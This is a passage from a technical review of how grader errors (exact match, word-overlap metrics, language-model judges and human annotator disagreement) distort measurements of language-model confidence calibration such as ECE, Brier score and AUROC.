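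Because exact match made no lenient errors here, hand-checking only the 74 answers it rejected would have corrected every label.

### Which label errors matter

Feng and colleagues derive an identity that shows how each wrong label affects the comparison. Let two confidence methods, A and B, give answer $i$ confidences $z_i^A$ and $z_i^B$. For a label $y_i$, the difference between their squared errors is

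$$(z_i^A - y_i)^2 - (z_i^B - y_i)^2 = (z_i^A)^2 - (z_i^B)^2 - 2y_i\,(z_i^A - z_i^B).$$

The label appears only in the last term. Replacing true correctness $y_i$ with the recorded label $\tilde y_i$ therefore changes the difference by $-2(z_i^A - z_i^B)(\tilde y_i - y_i)$. If $D$ is A's Brier score minus B's, averaging over all $n$ answers gives

$$D_{\text{recorded}} - D_{\text{true}} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i^A - z_i^B)(\tilde y_i - y_i).$$

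A wrong label shifts the comparison between two confidences in proportion to the gap between them. For one correct answer in the experiment, the raw confidence was 1.00 and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.72. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which shifted the comparison by −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (−1) = −0.56, in favour of isotonic regression.

A strict error always favours the method with lower confidence in that answer, and a lenient error does the opposite. In the experiment, the 48 strict errors moved the comparison by 0.342 points in total. The identity implies that the chosen methods gave those 48 correct answers confidences about 0.50 lower, on average, than the raw ones.

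The grader's overall error rate is therefore not enough to predict whether its labels will be misleading. Feng and colleagues showed this with a language-model judge whose labels led to the wrong choice of method for Qwen's TriviaQA answers. They shuffled the judge's errors among answers with the same dataset, model and human label, which kept the error rate the same but changed which answers were mislabeled. The wrong method was still chosen in only 8.2% of the shuffles.

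The identity is exact for the Brier score, but part of the 0.103-point loss came from reduced discrimination, because selection by exact match led to a constant confidence score in two of the six combinations. ECE has no equally simple identity, though marking correct answers wrong often makes the less confident method look better on ECE too.

### The cost in withheld answers

A system that gives only its more confident answers would have withheld many correct ones if it had used the methods chosen by exact match. With a threshold of 0.8, it would have accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than with raw confidence, and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones. About 82 in every 100 answers were correct, so it would have withheld at least 70% of its correct answers. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have accepted 28.4 fewer correct answers and 2.8 fewer wrong ones per 100, again compared with raw confidence.

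This tradeoff could still be worthwhile if wrong answers do enough harm. A threshold of 0.9 suits a system in which one wrong answer does as much harm as nine correct ones do good. With that weighting, the chosen methods scored higher than raw confidence, but the interval for the difference was wide and included zero, and the result depended on how the system treated 19 answers with a raw confidence of exactly 0.9.

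### A less conclusive repeat

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 255 new questions, choosing one calibration method for all models and datasets. Using exact match, they selected isotonic regression, which appeared 0.121 points better than raw confidence on 144 test answers. Under human labels, it was 0.017 points worse, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. Counting 32 refusals as failures widened this gap to 0.051 points, with an interval entirely above zero.

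In the repeat, exact match again moved the difference in favour of the recalibrated method, by 0.138 points, which confirms that it distorts the comparison. The repeat doesn't confirm that the resulting choice does real harm, because the four candidates had similar Brier scores under human labels, from 0.116 to 0.135, and choosing the wrong one made little difference.

### How often each grader is wrong

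In the first experiment, containment marked 19 correct answers as wrong, compared with 48 for exact match, but it also accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers. Overall, $J$ rose from 0.58 to 0.76. But switching to containment did not change which method ranked first when Feng and colleagues compared four confidence methods on 193 answers from the same study. Isotonic regression ranked first under containment, exact match and token F1, while raw confidence ranked first under human labels.

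They then compared nine graders on 998 answers from EVOUNA, a collection of answers to NQ and TriviaQA questions by five systems, including ChatGPT and New Bing. Annotators fact-checked 400 of the 998 answers and labeled 384 as either correct or incorrect. The researchers weighted those labels to represent the full sample. In the table, the lenient error is the average score a grader gives to wrong answers, and the strict error is the average amount by which its scores for correct answers fall short of 1. For graders that only answer yes or no, these are the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of correct answers rejected.

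The last two columns show the results of applying the noise formula from the previous section to a perfectly calibrated model, assuming a grader's error rates are the same at every confidence level.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Measured accuracy at confidence 0.5 | Measured accuracy at confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
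| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| BEM (trained to recognise equivalent answers) | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| PEDANTS (classifier based on quiz rules) | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Language-model judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Language-model judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Language-model judge, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
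| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Exact match is useless for measuring calibration on these answers. Its strict error is almost twice as high as in the first experiment, probably because that experiment asked for concise answers, whereas many EVOUNA answers are full sentences. Containment can handle full sentences but still makes a calibrated model look 25 points overconfident at confidence 0.9. At confidence 0.5, the lenient errors of BEM and PEDANTS make the same model look underconfident.

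Some errors come from the answer key rather than the matching. EVOUNA lists Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, but the correct answer is now Columbus. No string-matching rule can accept "Columbus" with that key, and the yes-or-no judge also rejected it. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, while about 4% of those it marks correct are factually wrong.

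FactForm is their grader, designed to catch these cases. A language model writes Wikipedia search queries from the question alone and summarises the results in a short note. A judge then fills in a fixed form, and a program converts its choices into a score. If the answer matches a reference, the program accepts the match. Otherwise it uses the note, or the judge's own knowledge if the note is inconclusive. The judge's estimate of whether the answer is correct contributes 10% of the final score.

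FactForm's average of lenient and strict error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best other grader. Feng and colleagues fixed the method and the success criteria before collecting the labels, which makes this stronger evidence than most comparisons of a new method with older ones. But the advantage has limits:

- On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the yes-or-no judge was more accurate, with an average error of 0.192 against 0.244.
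- With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge model instead of DeepSeek, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the ordinary judges on the answers they all scored.
- A misleading note can support a wrong answer. FactForm accepted 9 as the Beaufort number for a gale because the note described gales as covering forces 8 and 9.
- It costs about four times as much as an ordinary judge, and the tests cover only short factual questions in English.

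There is also little evidence that FactForm leads to better choices of confidence method. Using it led to the best method in the two earlier experiments, but its designers had used those answers to develop it. On the new EVOUNA answers, FactForm and six of the other eight graders led to isotonic regression, whose Brier score was 0.002 worse than the best method's.

### Answer length affects both the label and the confidence

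With word-overlap graders, answer length often breaks the noise formula's assumption that errors don't depend on confidence. If an answer of $L$ words contains the whole reference of $r$ words, its recall is 1 and its precision is $r/L$, so

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2r}{L+r}.$$

With a two-word reference, a matching cut-off of 0.5 rejects every correct answer longer than six words, and a cut-off of 0.3 rejects every one longer than 11. Confidence computed by multiplying token probabilities also tends to fall as answers get longer, so correct long answers tend to be both marked wrong and given low confidence.

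Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders with eight confidence methods, four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked the models to answer in a brief but complete sentence, which makes overlap scores especially sensitive to length. The AUROC ranking of the confidence methods depended on the grader, and the clearest evidence that length was responsible came from two baselines that only counted the tokens or characters in an answer. These baselines were competitive with real confidence methods under word-overlap and similarity graders, but ranked last under language-model judges.

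The researchers also collected four human judgements for each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed best with the human judgements. Agreement for ROUGE-L varied sharply with the cut-off, and the best cut-off depended on the dataset and on how wordy the answers were, so reusing a cut-off from an earlier paper is risky. Using only the recall part of ROUGE-L avoids the length penalty, but an answer that lists several candidates is marked correct if one of them is right. The researchers told the annotators to compare answers with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so this test could not detect errors in the reference answers.

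*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found similar reversals with a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3. On NQ-Open answers from a Mistral model, eRank, which measures variety in the model's internal representations, had the highest AUROC of six methods, at 0.925. When GPT-4o mini supplied the labels instead, eRank fell to 0.678 and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, came first with 0.729. In another test, repeating the sentences in the model's outputs four times raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

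Besides being a source of bias, answer length seems to carry some real information about correctness, though word-overlap graders exaggerate how much. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tended to be longer even under the judge's labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that length ranked among the top three of 14 methods in 31% of comparisons when averaging over several judges, and in 56% with the most favourable grader.

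These length results and Santilli and colleagues' proof cover only AUROC, but the same mechanism can also distort calibration error. In an invented example, half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and 80% of each are correct. One method gives short answers a confidence of 0.8 and long ones 0.3, while another gives every answer 0.8. The first method's true calibration error is 0.25, and the second's is 0.

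If a grader labels the short answers correctly but rejects so many correct long ones that their measured accuracy is 0.3, the worse method's measured calibration error becomes 0 and the better method's becomes 0.25.

The size of this effect in practice is unclear because none of these studies measured calibration error by answer length. It should be smaller for methods that normalise token probabilities by length, although the grader's errors would still lower measured accuracy.

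### Why an earlier study found that the grader hardly mattered

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy and checked whether its results depended on the grader. It compared semantic entropy with length-normalised entropy on the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an early open language model.

| TriviaQA grader | Accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, normalised entropy |
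|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 0.506 | 0.828 | 0.802 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 0.456 | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| Exact match | 0.394 | 0.828 | 0.808 |

AUROC on TriviaQA barely changed with the grader, and semantic entropy stayed ahead, so Kuhn and colleagues reasonably concluded that their results there were insensitive to the grader. In a hand check, their main grader, ROUGE-L above 0.3, agreed with human labels on 96% of TriviaQA answers.

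The most likely reason these results differ from those of Santilli and colleagues is the format of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues showed the model ten examples with very short answers, so its answers probably varied little in length and resembled the reference answers. They also compared only two methods in this check, and one was normalised for length. On CoQA, where the model gives longer answers to questions about a passage, exact match lowered semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.767 to 0.675 and removed almost all of its lead.

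*The Illusion of Progress* provides more direct evidence about format. For a Llama model, eRank's average AUROC was 0.127 higher under ROUGE-L than under the judge when the prompt contained no examples, but only 0.029 higher with five examples. Large differences remained for Mistral even with examples, so format isn't the whole explanation.

Accuracy is the most important column in the TriviaQA table for calibration, and it fell by 11 percentage points between the loosest and strictest graders. If a confidence method is overconfident at every level, its ECE is its mean confidence minus accuracy, so switching to exact match would raise its ECE by 0.11 while AUROC hardly moved. String matching can be good enough for ranking confidence methods when answers are short and consistent, but using ECE from the same labels still requires checking how many correct answers the grader rejects.

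## Are language-model judges accurate enough to label answers for calibration?

A language-model judge is accurate enough to reveal large calibration errors when the answers are short and it can compare them with a correct reference, but not to measure gaps of a few percentage points. Without a reference, its errors can be larger than the miscalibration the researcher wants to measure. Using several judges reduces random variation, but not the mistakes they share.

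### With and without a reference answer

A judge given the question and a reference answer checks whether the model's answer agrees with the reference. Without a reference, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, so it is likely to do worst on questions it couldn't answer itself.

*No Free Labels* (2025) tested this with 1,200 responses that people had labelled correct or incorrect. The questions came from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and a new set about business and finance. The paper measured the judges' agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.48 overall, but only 0.21 on questions it had answered wrongly. Human-written references raised its kappa on those questions to 0.67. With human references, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 overall, higher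 than GPT-4o without references.

The reference answer given to the judge has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. When the references were GPT-4o's own answers, checked by people, kappa was 0.61, which wasn't significantly worse than with human-written references. Checking a model's answers may therefore be a cheaper way to build an answer key than writing one.

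These results also suggest that a judge's error rate depends on how hard the question is. Confidence usually depends on difficulty too, so a judge without a reference answer will probably make more mistakes at some confidence levels than at others.

### Why overall agreement says too little

Evaluations of judges often report only a judge's overall agreement with people, or the difference between its scores and human scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested 13 judges on answers from nine models. Only the largest judges agreed reasonably well with people, and even their scores differed from human scores by up to 5 points. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, a 5-point error in its measured accuracy changes its ECE by 0.05.

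Strict errors, where the judge rejects a correct answer, lower measured accuracy, while lenient errors raise it, so two judges with similar agreement rates can have opposite effects on calibration. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of answers to Korean legal questions agreed with people 88.3% of the time. Strict errors made up 10.8% of all verdicts and lenient errors the remaining 0.9%, so measured accuracy was about 10 points too low. Most of the strict errors occurred when the reference answer was short and the model's answer gave more detail.

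In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern. They had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs, a task with no single right answer. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

High overall agreement can hide this leniency. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with people 91% of the time. If half the comments were invalid, the same judge would agree only about 60% of the time, and the measured accuracy would be 85.5% instead of the true 50%. Low-confidence bins in a reliability diagram usually contain many wrong answers, so a lenient judge distorts them most.

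Calibration research therefore needs sensitivity and specificity separately. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both on HaluEval QA, a dataset with one correct and one hallucinated answer to each question. Its experiments changed what the judge saw but kept the answers the same. The table's last two columns apply the noise formula to a perfectly calibrated model, assuming that the judge's error rates are the same at every confidence level.

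| Task and what the judge saw | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured accuracy at confidence 0.5 | Measured accuracy at confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA, reference answer (2026) | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| HaluEval QA, source text (2026) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| HaluEval QA, question and answer only (2026) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Code feedback, typical judge (2025) | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
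| Code feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

When the HaluEval judge is given a reference answer, its errors are small enough to detect that a model is 15 points overconfident, but too large to confirm that a model is calibrated to within 2 points. This result is probably optimistic because, as Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak note, a correct answer in this test repeats the reference, which makes it easy to accept. On the more varied EVOUNA answers in the previous section, a yes-or-no judge with references rejected about 20% of correct answers.

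Judges can also decline to give a verdict. When Feng and colleagues ran four graders on their development data, 79% to 89% of the answers labelled "cannot judge" were correct. Dropping such answers lowers measured accuracy if the rest of the test set has a smaller share of correct answers.

### Judges without references are not always lenient

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human labels on a subset showed that most of the changes were improvements. The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how often a typical judge is wrong.

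Judges that give ratings also tend to give high ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that the judges' ratings clustered near the top of the scale and varied between runs. A researcher who converts such ratings into correctness labels would need a high cut-off to reject many answers, and some labels would change from one run to the next.

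On HaluEval QA, however, the judge without a reference was too strict. It rejected 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and the answer, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer, which it then used as a reference. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts were also worded differently. Without the question, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was about 0.79, so it may be possible to recognize this dataset's hallucinated answers from their wording.

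A judge without a reference answer can therefore overstate or understate accuracy, depending on the task and the prompt, so researchers can't treat its estimate as an upper bound.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge given a reference answer may not follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four question-answering datasets with wrong ones and had 13 judges grade answers against the replacements, so that an answer matching the replacement should have counted as correct. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by up to 48.7 points, while GPT-5's fell by at most 2.8. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem for the vulnerable judges.

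The largest drops came from random replacements, such as a non-footballer given as the answer to a question about goalkeepers. Real answer keys rarely contain such errors. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's largest drop was 22.0 points.

Ignoring a false reference can even make a label more accurate. *No Free Labels* describes GPT-4o correctly accepting an answer about retirement accounts after identifying that the reference had swapped the definitions. The danger for calibration arises when a correct reference conflicts with something the judge learned that was wrong or is now outdated. The judge may then reject correct answers and accept a mistake that other models also make.

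### Averaging over judges and prompts

A researcher can make a confidence method, such as perplexity or answer length, look better by choosing a favourable grader. Across the 14 methods that Ielanskyi and colleagues tested, doing so raised a method's share of top-three rankings by an average of 17 percentage points.

Their remedy has three steps:

1. Grade the same answers several times, using different judge models and prompts.
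2. Compute each confidence method's AUROC separately for every set of labels.
3. Average the AUROCs.

Averaging over four judges roughly halved the random variation in AUROC, as expected if the judges vary mostly independently. Using more than about ten calls brought little further improvement.

The same procedure works for ECE, but averaging the judges' labels before computing ECE can give a different result from averaging their ECEs. Suppose a model is calibrated, and one judge measures its accuracy as 10 points too low in every bin while another measures it as 10 points too high. Each judge gives an ECE of 0.10, so the average is 0.10. If the researcher averages the labels first, the errors cancel and ECE is 0. Averaging the labels first never gives a higher ECE, but the lower value isn't always closer to the truth. If the model were overconfident, a mixture of strict and lenient judges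 could hide that. Reporting each judge's ECE shows how much the result depends on the judge.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested judges on tasks where a program could check correctness exactly. One task was to write text that satisfies fixed constraints. On that task, only the largest judges with a specially adapted prompt produced a ranking of the confidence methods that correlated with the ranking from the exact checks. Averaging over many judges does not remove the need to check that they can do the task.

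### Mistakes that judges share

Averaging works best when judges make different mistakes. If the errors of $K$ judges have the same variance and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the average of their verdicts is only as precise as the average of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated this for judges that choose the better of two responses. Their main group consisted of five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the figure above $1/\rho$, or about five.

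More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average individual judge.

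Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, since good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for their open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong much more often than the frontier models. Bad labels could make up a larger share of the frontier models' few apparent errors, so the test is weaker evidence about them. Choosing between two responses is also a different task from deciding whether an answer is correct.

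The formula for $K_{\text{eff}}$ describes random variation, and adding judges does not remove a bias they all share. In the code-feedback experiment, a majority vote of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. Jain and colleagues raised this to 30.9% by rejecting any comment that at least four judges called invalid. This rule still accepted 95.5% of valid comments, but more than two-thirds of the invalid ones also passed.

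Shared mistakes are especially harmful to calibration measurements if they occur mostly among confident answers. The nearest evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared language-model judges with a different kind of model trained to make grading decisions. That model made 84 confident errors, and the median verdict of three language models matched its wrong verdict on 73 of them. This suggests that a second judge, even one of a different type, is a poor check on confident mistakes. However, the paper measured a grader's confidence in its own verdict, not a model's confidence in its answer to a question.

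### When a model grades its own answers

The worst judge for calibration is one that makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in 90 of 100 samples when asked for the capital of Australia, so its answer-frequency confidence is 0.9. If the judge is the same model, has no reference answer, and accepts an answer when it matches a new one it generates, it will accept "Sydney" 90% of the time.

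For every question, an answer with frequency $z$ is accepted with probability $z$. Measured accuracy therefore equals confidence at every level, and the model looks perfectly calibrated even if all its answers are wrong.

Real judges see the answer before deciding and may reason about it, so they won't behave exactly like this. But even a partial overlap can hide most of a model's overconfidence. If 70% of a model's answers at confidence 0.9 are right, and a related judge accepts all of those and 60% of the wrong ones, measured accuracy is 0.88, and the model appears overconfident by 2 points instead of 20.

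Language models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or were more accurate.

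Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A weak judge could therefore make a stronger model look overconfident, and a strong judge could make a weaker model from the same company look less overconfident than it is.

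No study seems to have measured how ECE changes when the judge is the answering model or a closely related model. The closest result is from *No Free Labels*, where judges on average accepted wrong answers from their own model more often than wrong answers from other models, with every type of reference. The difference was particularly large when the judge had no reference or used one it had written itself, and smaller with human-written references.

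A judge from another company, given a correct reference answer, is therefore safer, but changing company isn't enough by itself because of the correlations among frontier models. Some human labels are still necessary. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, statistical correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

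### Long answers

A long answer can be partly right, so a single correctness label isn't very informative. Researchers can instead split the answer into claims, assign a confidence to each, and have an automatic fact-checker label each claim by comparing it with a source document. They can then compute ECE over the claims.

These labels are noisier than those for short answers with a good reference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims people have checked against documents. Balanced accuracy was 0.775 to 0.795 with the document and 0.565 to 0.587 without it. $J$ is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so under the noise formula a calibrated model's reliability diagram would have a slope of at most 0.59 with the document and 0.17 without. Supplying the document made much more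 difference than choosing a more expensive judge.

A reference answer is less useful for judging long answers, because a good one may include facts that the reference leaves out. On news summaries, the judge's balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with only the source article to 0.618 with a human-written summary added, because the judge rejected many correct sentences that the summary didn't cover.

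A claim can also be true without support in the document, or supported by a document that is wrong. ECE computed from these labels therefore measures whether confidence matches support from the chosen source rather than truth. Claims from one answer tend to share a topic and a source, so a fact-checker may get several of them wrong for the same reason. Confidence intervals will be too narrow unless they are computed by resampling whole answers instead of individual claims.

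## What should confidence match when annotators disagree?

If a question has a factual answer, confidence should match the probability that the answer is true, however many annotators get it wrong. If the question is ambiguous or a matter of judgement, it has no single true answer, and the usual proposal is that confidence should match the share of people who would give the answer. Majority-vote labels can recover the answer to a factual question, but on ambiguous questions they make a model look underconfident when its confidence exactly matches that share.

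### Two meanings of disagreement

Suppose 60% of survey respondents say that Toronto is the capital of Canada. The capital is Ottawa, so a model that answers "Toronto" should have a confidence near 0, and the 60% only shows how common the mistake is. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for variation that obscures a true label, such as the effects of inattention or unclear instructions, and "signal" for disagreement that arises because the task depends on people's own beliefs and experience.

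Ambiguous wording can also divide careful annotators. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, give examples from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 judgements per item. Annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing", 35 people chose correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither. Asking more people wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the answer depends on how loosely one uses "sewing".

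In some tasks, confidence could match either the annotators' split or the true rate. Suppose 60% of radiologists would call each tumour in a group malignant, and biopsies later show that 90% of the tumours are. A model that advises on treatment should give "malignant" a confidence of 0.9, but a model that predicts whether another radiologist would say "malignant" should give 0.6.

### When 60% of people say yes

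Take a set of yes/no items with no factual answer, on each of which 60% of people say yes. A model answers yes every time with confidence 0.6, so it matches people exactly. Its measured calibration depends on the label:

| Correctness label for each item | Expected accuracy | Gap from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the majority agrees with the model | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Whether one randomly chosen person agrees | 0.60 | 0 |
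| The share of people who agree | 0.60 | 0 |

If 60% of people agree with each of a model's answers, majority-vote labels will mark every answer correct, and the model would have to report a confidence of 1 to look calibrated. That can make sense if the user wants to know what the majority thinks, since anyone who knows that 60% of a population says yes should be almost certain that a large poll will have a majority for yes. But it will mislead a user who reads the confidence as the chance that another person would agree.

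### The case against majority-vote calibration

Baan and colleagues require that a model count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts the exact distribution of human judgements. ECE against the majority vote penalizes such a model wherever people disagree, because the model always ranks the majority's choice first, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is lower than 1.

They propose three measures that compare a model's probabilities with the human shares on each item:

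- **Entropy calibration error (EntCE)** is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the human shares. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly, so a negative value means that the model is more decided than people are.
- **Ranking calibration score (RankCS)** is the proportion of items on which the model puts all the classes in the same order as people do.
- **Distribution calibration error (DistCE)** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares.

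For example, if annotators split 62%, 25% and 13% over three classes and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the model ranks the classes in the same order as the annotators. Its DistCE is (0.18 + 0.10 + 0.08)/2 = 0.18, and its EntCE is about −0.43 bits.

To test the measures, Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a text classifier, on ordinary natural language inference data and ran it on about 1,500 ChaosNLI items. They then applied temperature scaling.

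| Measure | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle had the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling almost eliminated ECE but barely changed DistCE. It reduced the largest errors on individual items but left fewer items with almost no error, and the model went from more certain than people to less certain.

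The oracle's ECE of 0.25 means that the majority's share averaged about 75%. The ECE is this high partly because ChaosNLI deliberately contains items on which at most three of the five original annotators had agreed, so the problem would be smaller on ordinary data. The comparison also puts temperature scaling at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers chose the scaling constant that gave the lowest ECE against the majority, not the one that best fitted the human shares.

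DistCE is also stricter than calibration. Suppose a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6 on every item, but 90% of people say yes to half of the items and 30% say yes to the rest. Across all items, a randomly chosen person says yes 60% of the time, so the model is calibrated in the sense used so far. Its DistCE is still 0.3, because its probability is off by 0.3 on every item. A high DistCE can therefore come from miscalibration or from failing to tell clear items from ambiguous ones.

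### Working with a few expert labels

Earlier medical work separated these two kinds of error. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, considered cases that several experts have labelled. Let $Z$ be the model's probability for a class, $Q$ the share of all experts who would choose that class for this case, and $C$ the average of $Q$ over cases with the same $Z$. Then

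$$E[(Q-Z)^2] = \underbrace{E[(C-Z)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{E[(Q-C)^2]}_{\text{cases not told apart}}.$$

In the last example the first term is 0 and the second is 0.09.

Nobody observes $Q$, only the share $s_i$ among the $n_i$ experts who labelled case $i$. Replacing $Q$ with $s_i$ inflates the left-hand side, because a small panel's share differs from the population's by chance. Mimori and colleagues prove that the following estimate is unbiased for $N$ cases:

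$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(s_i - z_i)^2 - \frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{n_i-1}\right].$$

If five experts label each case and the true share is 0.6, a model that outputs exactly 0.6 would have an average uncorrected squared error of 0.048, the square root of which is about 22 percentage points. The correction brings the average squared error to zero, but it needs at least two labels per case because it divides by $n_i - 1$.

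One label per case is enough to measure miscalibration alone, provided that the expert who labels each case is chosen at random. With one label per case, the researchers' estimate of miscalibration is the debiased binned estimator that Kumar and colleagues used. More labels per case make the estimate more precise.

DistCE has no such correction. In the 60% example, a perfect model would have an average DistCE of 0.17 with five annotators per item, 0.09 with 20 and 0.04 with 100, and adding more items wouldn't reduce these figures. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures need a reliable estimate of the human distribution, that most datasets don't provide one, and that researchers need to better understand how many annotations are enough.

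*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) partly answers this question for training data. On ChaosNLI, labels from 10 annotators per item gave 91% of the improvement that 100 annotators gave in matching the human distribution. Teaching a model which items people disagree about took more annotators. For that, 10 gave 74% of the improvement and 50 gave 98%. These thresholds come from a task with three classes, and Kohli used all 100 judgements to decide when to stop training, so a real project with 10 annotators might do somewhat worse.

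A confidence of 0.5 can also mean either that experts are evenly split on every case or that they are unanimous on each one but the model can't predict their answer. Two experts would disagree half the time in the first situation and never in the second. Mimori and colleagues therefore trained an extra output that estimates how much of the model's uncertainty comes from disagreement between experts.

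The approach was tested on more than 90,000 images of blood cells, each sorted into one of 22 types by an average of 5.67 technologists. It reduced the calibration error of the predicted disagreement from 0.063 to 0.041. Temperature scaling alone raised the error slightly, to 0.066, but the two methods together reduced it to 0.026. The approach assumes that the technologists are equally skilled, so it treats a mistake by one of them as real uncertainty about the cell.

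### Soft Mean ECE

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes a simpler change, which is to keep the bins of ordinary ECE but replace each 0 or 1 label with a probability:

$$\text{Soft Mean ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \overline{p}_m - \text{conf}_m\rvert,$$

where $\overline{p}_m$ is the average probability label in bin $m$. The label could be the share of annotators who agree, an expert's stated probability or another model's output. If every label is 0 or 1, the result is ordinary ECE. Despite the similar abbreviation, the measure is unrelated to smooth ECE.

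In Leznik's simulations, the true probability of "yes" rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1. One model gives exactly this probability, and another exaggerates it. Soft Mean ECE is 0 for the exact model and 0.076 for the overconfident one. Ordinary ECE reverses their order, with 0.116 for the exact model and 0.040 for the overconfident one. With 10,000 answers, the exact model's ordinary ECE is still 0.115.

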